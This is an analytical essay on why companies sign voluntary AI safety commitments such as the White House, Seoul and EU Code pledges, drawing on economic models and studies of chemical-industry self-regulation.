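| Host favours local companies | Local | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| Host favours local companies | Foreign | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Local companies are keener | Local | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Local companies are keener | Foreign | 60 | 18 | 42 |

In both cases the published list has 54 local names and 18 foreign ones, and only the numbers of companies asked and refusing differ. If the host favours local companies, local refusals outnumber foreign ones three to one. If local companies are keener to sign, foreign refusals outnumber local ones seven to one.

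The Indian evidence fits both explanations. The government knew the four companies well through its support programme, which made an invitation more likely. The same programme gave them a reason to accept. According to PIB, the IndiaAI Mission offers more than 38,000 specialised AI chips at 65 rupees an hour, nearly a third of the average price worldwide. A start-up that depends on cheap government computing may not want to refuse a minister who asks for its signature.

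CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, has proposed making that incentive explicit, so that companies might have to adopt a voluntary framework before they can win public contracts or IndiaAI funding. The proposal isn't evidence that the four signers faced any such condition. If a government did adopt it, local companies that need the money would be much more likely to sign if asked, but OpenAI and Google would be hardly any more likely to.

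Both explanations can be true, and in India's case they probably are. Vaishnaw wanted domestic companies beside the global ones, and a small company gains from being seen with them. There is less evidence about Naver and Samsung. The UK government emphasized geographic spread, so the hosts probably sought out Asian signers, but that doesn't show whether either company needed persuading.

To separate the explanations, a researcher would need a list of the companies each host approached, their replies, and the dates. If the ministry sent the first message, the host probably picked the company, whereas a company that made first contact volunteered. But officials who want to avoid an embarrassing refusal may phone a company to ask whether it would sign, and send a formal invitation only if it says yes. The written record would then contain almost no refusals, even if many companies had said no.

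The British and Indian governments announced who had agreed but didn't say whom they had asked or who had declined. The names of the reported guests at the Accord lunch are the closest thing to a public record of invitations, but they don't show who received Zuckerberg's draft. Britain, South Korea and India have freedom-of-information laws, so a researcher could request the correspondence about Seoul and New Delhi, although officials may withhold commercially sensitive parts.

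The equivalent US law does not cover the White House's own offices while a president is in power. Presidential records generally open to requests five years after the president leaves office, though some stay closed for longer. The files on the 2023 commitments could therefore start to open in January 2030, and those on the Accord in 2034 if Trump serves out his term. Messages that Zuckerberg sent only to other executives would remain private.

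## Signing for reputation, and what a signature shows about conduct

A company that a host invites to sign must still decide whether the promise is worth making. Signing may help it with regulators, customers and investors, but the benefit open to every signer is reputation, because a signer can tell the public that it has promised to develop AI safely. The best evidence on whether signers behave more safely comes from older schemes in other industries.

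### When signing pays

Suppose a company considers only its own interests. It will sign if

B > p × c

B is the benefit of being on the list, c is what the promise would cost the company if it ever applied, and p is the probability that it will apply. The right-hand side is therefore the expected cost of signing.

Suppose a company would gain a reputation benefit worth $10 million by promising to hold back any model that is too dangerous, and holding back a model would cost it $100 million. A company far from the frontier might see only a 1% chance that it will ever build such a model, so it signs because its expected cost is $1 million (0.01 × $100 million). A leading developer that puts the chance at 80% refuses because its expected cost is $80 million.

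The list then includes the company that will probably never have to keep the promise and omits the one that probably would. Economists call this adverse selection, in which a voluntary scheme tends to attract the firms that gain most from the label and do least to earn it. The company that signed may fully intend to keep its word, but signing requires it to give up very little.

If B and c are the same for every company, a company signs when its p is below B ÷ c, which is 0.1 here. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

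| Case | B | c | Distant company's expected cost | Leader's expected cost | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10 | 100 | 1 | 80 | Distant company only |
| Tiny benefit | 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 80 | Neither |
| Large benefit | 100 | 100 | 1 | 80 | Both |
| Cheap promise | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 8 | Both |

For any values of B and c at which the leader signs, the distant company also signs, because its expected cost is always lower.

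A promise can be easy to make because its wording is loose. The Seoul signers set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, so a company could set them high enough that it would rarely have to hold back a model. A promise is also easy to make if nobody checks whether it is kept. If getting caught breaking a promise would cost a company $100 million, but the company expects to get away with it nine times out of ten, the average cost of breaking it is only $10 million.

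Leaders probably gain more from signing than distant companies do. Reporters, legislators and potential employees pay more attention to OpenAI's safety promises than to G42's, so OpenAI would attract more criticism for refusing. With the starting numbers, the leader signs if its own B is above $80 million, eight times the distant company's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all five commitments, as we would expect if their B were that large. But they would also have signed if they expected the promises to cost them almost nothing, so their signatures don't show which explanation is right.

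IBM and Naver resemble the distant company in the example, and Samsung probably does too. A promise to hold back a dangerous frontier model is unlikely to affect them soon, so even a small gain in reputation would be reason enough to sign. Their own accounts of their motives add little. The UK government published a statement from only one of the three, IBM, and a company that signed because the promise required little of it would explain itself in public much like one that believed in the commitment.

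### When a signature is a signal

A signal is an act from which outsiders can learn something about a company because a different kind of company would find it harder. A university degree can be a signal if able students find the exams easier than other students do. A signature can be a signal only if B or c differs between companies.

Suppose one leading developer is careful and already tests its models thoroughly, and would delay a dangerous one even without a promise. Signing adds only $10 million to its costs if the promise applies, so its expected cost is $8 million (0.8 × 10). It signs because the benefit, $10 million, is larger. A careless leader would have to change its plans, so its expected cost is still $80 million and it refuses. Among leaders, then, a signature would show that a company is careful.

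But the company far from the frontier still signs, whether or not it is careful, because its expected cost is at most $1 million. A reader who sees only the list can't tell whether a signer is careful or just far from the frontier.

The host could keep distant companies out by making every signer pay something from the start. If signing required a $15 million outside audit, and being on the list were worth $30 million to leaders and $10 million to distant companies, only the leaders would gain by signing.

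| Company | Benefit | Audit | Expected cost of the promise | Total cost | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant company | 10 | 15 | 1 | 16 | No |
| Careful leader | 30 | 15 | 8 | 23 | Yes |
| Careless leader | 30 | 15 | 80 | 95 | No |

Now only companies that are both careful and at the frontier sign. This depends on leaders gaining more from signing than other companies do. If the careful leader also gained only $10 million, it would refuse too, and the list would be empty.

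A company could sign most of the voluntary safety commitments with no up-front expense beyond some staff time. The Accord of September 2026 required somewhat more, since its signers agreed to hire an outside auditor.

### Responsible Care

To test these ideas, researchers need records on both the companies that joined a scheme and those that stayed out. They have such records for the American chemical industry because US law requires larger plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners have promised to reduce them.

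The chemical industry had a poor reputation in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones.

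The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergencies. Every member had to adopt it. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and by the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments give their signers much the same freedom.

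King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. To measure how well known a firm was, they asked business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

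Members polluted more than similar firms and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. Adverse selection predicts this, because a firm with a bad record has more to gain from a label that makes it look like other firms. But members were also larger and better known, which supports the view that prominent companies gain more from signing. A list of signers can therefore include both firms hiding bad records and well-known firms protecting their reputations.

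Joining didn't seem to make firms cleaner. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with itself over time, but that test relied only on the firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

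Comparing members with non-members is hard because firms chose whether to join. If firms that find pollution difficult to reduce are keener to join, they will improve slowly whatever the programme does. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from firms' reasons for joining. They used the fact that a firm joins as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately.

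Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with an example. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join but has no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then change more than those of similar plants, membership is the likely cause. The method fails if Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, because one plant would then directly affect the other.

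In the published study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no significant average effect, with plausible values ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

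The programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year per 100 plants. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents than to cut emissions because accidents make the news. An explosion at one plant damages the whole industry's reputation, whereas a slow rise in emissions may go unnoticed. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its programme. The programme seems to have helped the industry's reputation, even though the promised cut in pollution did not follow.

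### Schemes with audits

The political scientists Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, are more hopeful about voluntary schemes. They compare a scheme to a club whose members take on a burden that benefits the public, such as reducing pollution, and in return share a good reputation that non-members can't use. One member's use of that reputation doesn't reduce its availability to the others.

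Membership of a scheme improves a firm's reputation only if outsiders have reason to believe that members keep their commitments. Potoski and Prakash describe three ways to stop members from taking the credit without doing so: outside audits, penalties and publication of members' records. Each makes membership more informative, but strict schemes cost more to join and so tend to attract fewer firms. If every firm joins a lax scheme, membership doesn't help outsiders identify the best ones. Some schemes address this by awarding grades. LEED, an American scheme for green buildings, has four, from certified to platinum. None of the five AI commitments grades its signers, although xAI signed only one chapter of the EU Code, which comes close to a partial grade.

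Potoski and Prakash had earlier studied ISO 14001, an international standard for how organisations manage their effect on the environment. A facility can spend from $25,000 to over $100,000 on setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it, and needs a new audit every year to stay certified. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified American facilities with more than 3,500 uncertified ones. After adjusting for the facilities' reasons for joining, they estimated that certification reduced the share of months in which a facility broke air pollution rules by 7.7 percentage points, a large effect given that the sample average was 11.4%. *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), a study of over 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than the rest.

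Facilities with middling records were more likely to seek certification than those that always or never obeyed the rules. The certificate was therefore a poor guide to a facility's past conduct. If it was useful to outsiders, that was mainly because facilities improved after joining.

Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits explain why ISO 14001 worked better than Responsible Care, but they didn't test this directly. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, which allowed a partial test. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covers 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and finds that certification had no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Audits may do more for compliance with specific rules than for rare events, or the programme may already have prevented the accidents that were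 easiest to prevent. Either way, auditing a voluntary promise does not guarantee better behaviour.

### Do promises screen companies or constrain them?

Signers may behave better than non-signers because companies that already behaved well are the ones that sign (screening), or because signing changes what companies do (constraint).

Suppose signers test 80% of their models for dangerous abilities before release, while non-signers test 50%, as they always have. Suppose also that only the promise could have changed how much signers test. If signers already tested 80% before they signed, the whole gap comes from screening. If they used to test 50%, it all comes from constraint. If they used to test 70%, 20 points come from screening and 10 from constraint. The gap after signing is the same in all three cases, so a researcher also needs to know how both groups behaved beforehand.

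Political scientists have debated whether treaties change how governments behave or mainly attract governments that would have behaved that way anyway. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions, and she concluded that the commitment constrained them. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) challenged this conclusion. Some of the reasons a government accepts the article, such as its existing commitment to open trade, are hard to observe and also affect its later behavior. When von Stein accounted for them statistically, the commitment seemed to have little effect of its own.

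Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them, so evidence of screening doesn't disprove constraint. They also questioned the assumptions behind von Stein's statistics. When they compared countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that hadn't, most of the difference in behaviour remained. Their comparison accounts only for traits that researchers can measure, while von Stein's method relies on assumptions about unmeasured traits.

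Simmons and Hopkins are right in principle that a promise can both screen signers and constrain them, as the careful leader described earlier shows. Signing required little change from that company because it already behaved well, which is screening. Once it has signed, breaking its word would damage its reputation, so the promise may also stop it from cutting corners when a competitor gets ahead.

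A customer who wants a careful supplier can use the list if signers behave better, whether because careful companies are more likely to sign or because signing makes companies more careful. But a government that wants to make AI safer by gathering more signatures needs signing to change what companies do. If the list only identifies companies that were already careful, every company will behave as it did before.

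### How the White House signers scored

The most detailed evidence on AI companies comes from Wang and colleagues, who examined how well the 16 White House signers had kept their 2023 promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to look for weaknesses. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

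The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed a year after the first companies and had less time to publish anything.

| Group of signers | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
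| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Other signers | 10 | 40.7% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, so it is hard to tell whether higher scores go with signing early or with forum membership. Inflection AI, the only early signer outside the forum, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early did not itself lead to higher scores.

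Wang and colleagues think the early signers' business practices probably fitted the promises better from the start, which would be screening. They doubt that extra time explains the early signers' higher scores, because the September signers also had more than 15 months.

The leading developers' high scores don't contradict the prediction that voluntary promises attract laggards, because the prediction is about the difference between companies that sign and companies that refuse, and Wang and colleagues scored only signers. Signers would be the better group if companies that refused would have averaged 30%, but the worse group if they would have averaged 60%. A researcher could find out by asking the same 30 questions about developers that never signed the White House commitments, such as Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. To see whether signing changed anything, the researcher would also need to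 know what all the companies were doing before July 2023.

The scores also measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may have had good security but kept the details secret, since describing your defences can help an attacker. A company can also score well by publishing an impressive policy and then ignoring it.

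Fourteen of the 16 signers got full marks for the promise to label AI-generated sound and images, but eight of the 16 don't make models that produce either, so they kept the promise without having to do anything. In the decision rule, their p was zero. Apple does make such models and scored zero on the promise.

Some other promises overlap with what companies want to do anyway. All 16 signers publish what their models can do, which is also how they sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. If most points came from promises like the one to publish capabilities, a company could score fairly high without changing its behaviour much.

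IBM scored 53%, the highest of the ten signers outside the forum, so by this measure, at least, it did not sign only for the reputation. Samsung, Naver and G42 never signed the White House commitments, so they have no comparable score.

### Have the Seoul signers published their frameworks?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a signer has published one. It also applied from the start to signers far from the frontier.

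By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signers had published a framework, according to an earlier version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Four of the 20 had signed only days before the summit and could hardly have met the deadline. But even if all four were among the eight without a framework, four of the original 16 had still not published one a year and a half after signing.

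The best-known developers had done better. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, reviewed eight companies, six of which had signed in Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. All six had published a framework. If the Institute and the November count used the same standard for what counts as a framework, the signers without one were all among the other 14.

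This fits the decision rule if we add that a company gets much of the reputational benefit on the day the host announces its name, while the work of writing a framework comes later. A prominent developer can expect journalists and campaigners to notice if it misses the deadline. A less prominent one has less reason to finish its framework, because hardly anyone may notice if it doesn't.

A company that publishes a framework must also put it into practice. The institute judged that two of the six signers had largely done this and two were still working on it, but it couldn't tell how far the other two had got. The highest grade relied on companies' own answers to a survey, so it is weaker evidence than an outside inspection would be.

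Later counts will be harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues note that since 1 January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If one of the missing frameworks has appeared since then, the company may have published it to keep the promise it made in Seoul or to obey the California law.

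## Signing because of regulation

Regulation can lead a company to sign a commitment. If a law has already passed, signing may be the easiest way to obey it. If legislators are still considering a law, companies may sign in the hope that legislators will drop it. A company that expects a law to pass regardless may sign to influence what the law requires.

### What signing the EU Code gives a provider

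The EU's AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the main duties. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

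The Code sets out practical measures that satisfy these duties and, according to the European Commission, adds none of its own. Signing works as follows:

1. A senior executive, or someone else with the authority to bind the company, signs a form and emails it to the Commission.
2. The company puts the Code's measures into practice.
3. When the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, wants to know how the company complies with the Act, the company points to those measures.
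4. The AI Office concentrates on checking that the company follows the Code.

The Commission and a board of EU member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. A signer therefore knows in advance what the regulator will accept, which is what the Commission means by more legal certainty. Signers also have less paperwork. For example, the transparency chapter includes a ready-made form for documenting a model.

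The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The company may therefore have to study the Code closely even if it refuses to sign. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the AI Office will know less about what the company is doing.

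### What changed in August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. It promised that, until then, it would treat signers that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith, which was a reason to sign early. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

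The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Suppose a company has a turnover of €10 billion, so its maximum fine is €300 million. It estimates a 5% chance of a fine if it designs its own measures and a 2% chance if it follows the Code. If any fine would be the maximum, the expected fines are:

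Own measures: 0.05 × €300 million = €15 million

Code: 0.02 × €300 million = €6 million

Signing saves the company an average of €9 million in fines, in addition to any saving on paperwork. This figure assumes the maximum fine. A real fine would probably be well below that, so the saving would be smaller. Before August 2026, signing saved nothing in fines.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signers could expect smaller fines as well as less scrutiny. Companies can refuse to sign without breaking any law, so the US administration went too far when, as Bertuzzi also reported, it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But the regulator that offers signers lighter treatment can also fine them, so companies are under more pressure to sign the Code than to sign a summit declaration.

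The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

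One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission has not named them, so outsiders can't check whether non-signers received more requests than signers, as the Commission had warned. But companies that didn't take part in the talks probably hadn't signed the Code either. If none of them had, more than 52 companies provide general-purpose models in the EU, including the 22 that have signed all or part of the Code. The signers would then be fewer than half of all the companies that can sign, counting both frontier developers and others.

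Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects a company either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Code has also become the standard for companies that refused to sign it.

### Why Dweve, Open Hippo and Pleias sign

Small providers such as Dweve, Open Hippo and Pleias have a good reason to sign even if they never build a frontier model, because the transparency and copyright chapters apply to them too. A company with a few dozen employees has to document its model and adopt a copyright policy just as Google does, but is less likely to have lawyers who can work out what the Act requires. The Code gives it a form to fill in and measures that the regulator has already accepted.

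The safety and security chapter concerns only models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones and have a significant effect on the EU market. Other providers may sign this chapter if they specify which of their models they will apply it to, so a signature on it does not prove that the signer has a frontier model either.

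Two of the Commission's rules make the list an even less reliable count. A "potential future provider" may sign, so a listed company might not have released any model. The Commission also publishes only the names of signers that agree to be named, so a company could have signed without appearing on the list.

The number of signers depends mainly on how many companies the law affects and how many of those find the Code useful. For example, a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, had 190 signers, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The labelling rules also cover companies that only use AI, so the signers include the jeweller Bulgari and the airline Lufthansa, and the list can't serve as a count of frontier developers.

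The AI Office should have a much better count in its own files, because providers must notify it of any model with systemic risk that they intend to put on the EU market. Notification is compulsory and applies only to the most advanced models, so this count avoids most of the problems of a self-selected sample. It would still miss developers that don't sell in Europe.

### Why xAI signed one chapter

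xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It announced at the time that it supported AI safety but believed other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 is far above the Act's compute threshold, so xAI has to meet the safety duties whether or not it signs the safety chapter. Signing gives it an easier way to show that it complies. xAI opted out of the transparency and copyright chapters, but those legal duties still apply, and it has to show the AI Office by other means that it meets them.

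The Commission mentions xAI in a separate sentence below the main list. Someone who counts only the names in the list will include Dweve and Open Hippo but leave out xAI, which trained one of the largest known models of 2025.

### Why the reported totals differ

Journalists and officials have given different totals for the Code's signers. Euronews reported 26 in August 2025, and *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 the following February. By August 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 names plus xAI, and it was unchanged in September.

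| Time | Names in the main list | With xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 26, if Euronews left out xAI | 26 or 27 |
| Around February 2026 | 28 | 29 |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | 22 |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | 22 |

Part of the difference comes from whether xAI is counted. An earlier version of the European Commission page has 28 names in its main list, so the newsletter's 29 must include xAI, while the figure of 21 leaves it out. With xAI counted both times, the total fell by seven, from 29 to 22.

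The number of signers could rise from 26 to 29 because companies could join at any time, and the Commission had warned that some signatures would take time to appear. If Euronews left xAI out of the 26, only two names were new.

The later fall is harder to explain. Eight names disappeared: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One name, AI Studio Delta, was added. These changes had happened by 1 August 2026, when the European Commission page listed 21 names, so the list shrank before the power to fine took effect.

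The Commission gives no reason for the disappearance of eight companies from the list. They may have withdrawn because they feared enforcement, as the rules let a signer withdraw at any time and the timing fits. But several other explanations fit equally well. The AI Office may have removed organisations that turned out not to provide general-purpose models. Some signers may have asked it to stop publishing their names, or may have closed, merged or changed their names. AI Studio Delta could be one of the eight under a new name. A researcher would have to ask the AI Office or the eight organisations to find out.

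More than a quarter of the 28 names in the main list disappeared, but no well-known developer left. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were all there before and after. Using the length of the list to track the number of frontier developers would therefore have shown a sharp fall, even though nothing had changed at the frontier.

### Promising in order to prevent a law

Companies can also sign when there is no law yet, to make one less likely. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out how this could work in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first decide how much to improve voluntarily. People who want a law have to spend time and money organising and lobbying for it, and if firms have already improved enough, the law would add too little to be worth that effort.

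A simplified version, in which a campaign always succeeds, has one condition. People will campaign if

G − V > K

G is what the law would be worth to its supporters, V is what firms' voluntary actions are worth to them, and K is the cost of campaigning for the law. To prevent the law, firms must raise V to at least G − K. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Case | G | K | V needed to prevent the law |
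|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Campaigning gets cheaper | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| An accident makes the law more valuable | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Campaigning is very expensive | 100 | 120 | 0 |

Firms take more voluntary action as the threat of a law grows, and none if there is no threat. They do only the minimum needed to prevent the law, and only if that costs them less than the law would.

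Preventing a law in this way needn't harm the public. With the starting numbers, people who campaign get a law worth $100 million but spend $30 million campaigning, which leaves them with $70 million. If firms act voluntarily, people get the same $70 million without a campaign. This holds only if firms do what they promise and keep doing it after the campaigners disband.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, because people who already belong to a group are easier to organise. Firms reduced their toxic releases more where membership was higher, as the model predicts. But places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who care about pollution, and firms may have been responding to them rather than to the threat of a law.

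### Did the White House signers want to prevent a law?

The White House commitments of July 2023 are a natural test of this theory because the threat of regulation was growing when the first seven companies signed. Ee and O'Brien mention that the vice-president had met the heads of leading AI companies that May, and that two senators had proposed a bill to examine whether AI could help people develop biological weapons.

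The companies said they intended their promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. They may have accepted that a law was coming and been filling the gap until then. But a company that hoped to prevent a law could have agreed to the same wording, since it would lose nothing if no law came.

Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation", and the evidence since then fits either. President Biden issued an executive order on AI three months after the companies made the commitments, so they clearly did not prevent all government action. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI in the following three years, but it might not have passed one without the commitments either.

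The commitments also differ from the model in that the White House signers had only made promises, whereas the firms Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett studied had reduced their emissions. By Wang and colleagues' scoring, the signers had publicly kept about half of their promises by the end of 2024. If legislators had assumed the companies would keep every promise, the companies could have prevented a law by doing less than the model requires.

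Another difficulty is that every company benefits if a law doesn't pass, even those that promised nothing, so each has a reason to let its competitors make the promises. The White House reduced this problem by gathering the leading companies together, because the absence of Google or OpenAI would have been obvious and might have made the effort look like a failure. Salesforce or Adobe could hardly have changed the outcome by refusing, so the wish to prevent a law is a weak explanation for their signatures in September.

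Promises made to prevent a law should attract politically influential companies, while a code that helps companies comply with a law also attracts small ones. A list of politically influential companies may overlap more with the group of frontier developers, but it would still miss a small developer with an excellent model.

### Signing to influence the rules

Signers of the EU Code can join a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. It first met on 30 January 2026. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signers joined. Members discuss how to apply the Code and may comment on the AI Office's guidance, but the AI Office also continues to hold public consultations.

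The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, shows what a member can gain. Some companies' safety frameworks include "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases in which a company considers making its models more capable because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told members at the meeting to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

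A frontier developer benefits from knowing the AI Office's view before the fines begin. Members that attended the meeting heard that view 16 days before the AI Office could impose fines, while everyone else had to wait for its published account until the day after it gained that power. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* gives the publication date as 3 August.

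There is little public evidence that members have changed the regulator's view, even though they hear it early. Companies could also influence the Code without signing it. The drafting involved more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions, and a company could argue for weaker copyright rules at that stage and then decline to sign. Signing matters more for later changes, because the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years and will share any new text with signers for their consideration.

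The Accord of September 2026 could let its signers influence regulation earlier, since it allows for its measures to become law later. If Congress used the Accord as a starting point, Meta and Nvidia would have helped to draft part of the law before any legislator saw it. Companies that did not sign would have to argue against a text their competitors had already accepted. However, Congress could ignore the Accord.

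### The same law, different choices

The law can't be the whole explanation, because companies under the same law choose differently. Google signed the EU Code, xAI signed a third of it and Meta refused, though all three sell general-purpose models in Europe and face the same maximum fine in percentage terms.

But a law can affect every company's choice and still lead them to choose differently, because following the Code costs some companies more than others. Suppose each company compares the cost of following the Code with the cost of showing compliance in another way, including any expected fines. The amounts below are in millions of euros.

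| Company | Following the Code | Another way | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small provider with no legal department | 0.1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Large provider that already does most of what the Code asks | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Large provider that would have to change how it collects training text | 60 | 20 | No |

The third company refuses even though the law makes refusing expensive. Its models may be as good as the second company's, so its absence from the list would not show whether it is at the frontier.

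Unless someone measures the costs beforehand, this answer can explain almost any decision afterwards by supposing that the costs were right for it. Meta provides a slightly better test, because it refused the first Code but signed the EU's other code, on labelling AI-generated content. Both codes help companies comply with the AI Act, so a general refusal to cooperate with the Act can't explain Meta's decision. Something about the first Code, or about Meta's circumstances when it refused, must have made the difference.

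Google's decision also suggests that companies weigh costs and benefits rather than simply approve or disapprove of the law. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it was worried that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, but it signed anyway.

The best evidence that the law leads companies to sign is the 13 organisations that signed the EU Code but none of the other four commitments. Most are small companies that might otherwise have had little reason to sign anything. But the Code was the only one of the five that a company could join by sending in a form. Some of the 13 might also have signed the Seoul commitments if Britain and South Korea had accepted signatures by email.

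## Signing for access to chips, capital and customers

A company may also sign because it needs something that an outsider controls, such as an export licence, an investment, a public contract or a large order. Signing helps if the official or executive who decides is readier to trust a company that has made public promises about safety. The EU Code is backed by a law, so signing it makes selling models in Europe easier. No such law backs the other four commitments, so signing them helps only if the person deciding takes it into account.

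The value of the credential to a company is

(q₁ − q₀) × A

A is the value of access, q₁ is the probability that a company gets access if it signs, and q₀ is the probability that it gets access if it doesn't sign.

Suppose a company wants chips that would earn it $1 billion, and it thinks signing would raise its chance of getting an export licence from 60% to 61%. Signing is then worth $10 million (0.01 × $1 billion), as much as the reputation benefit in the earlier example. But in 99 cases out of 100, the official would make the same decision either way. A company can therefore have a good reason to sign for access even if signing rarely changes the decision, which makes this motive hard to prove or rule out.

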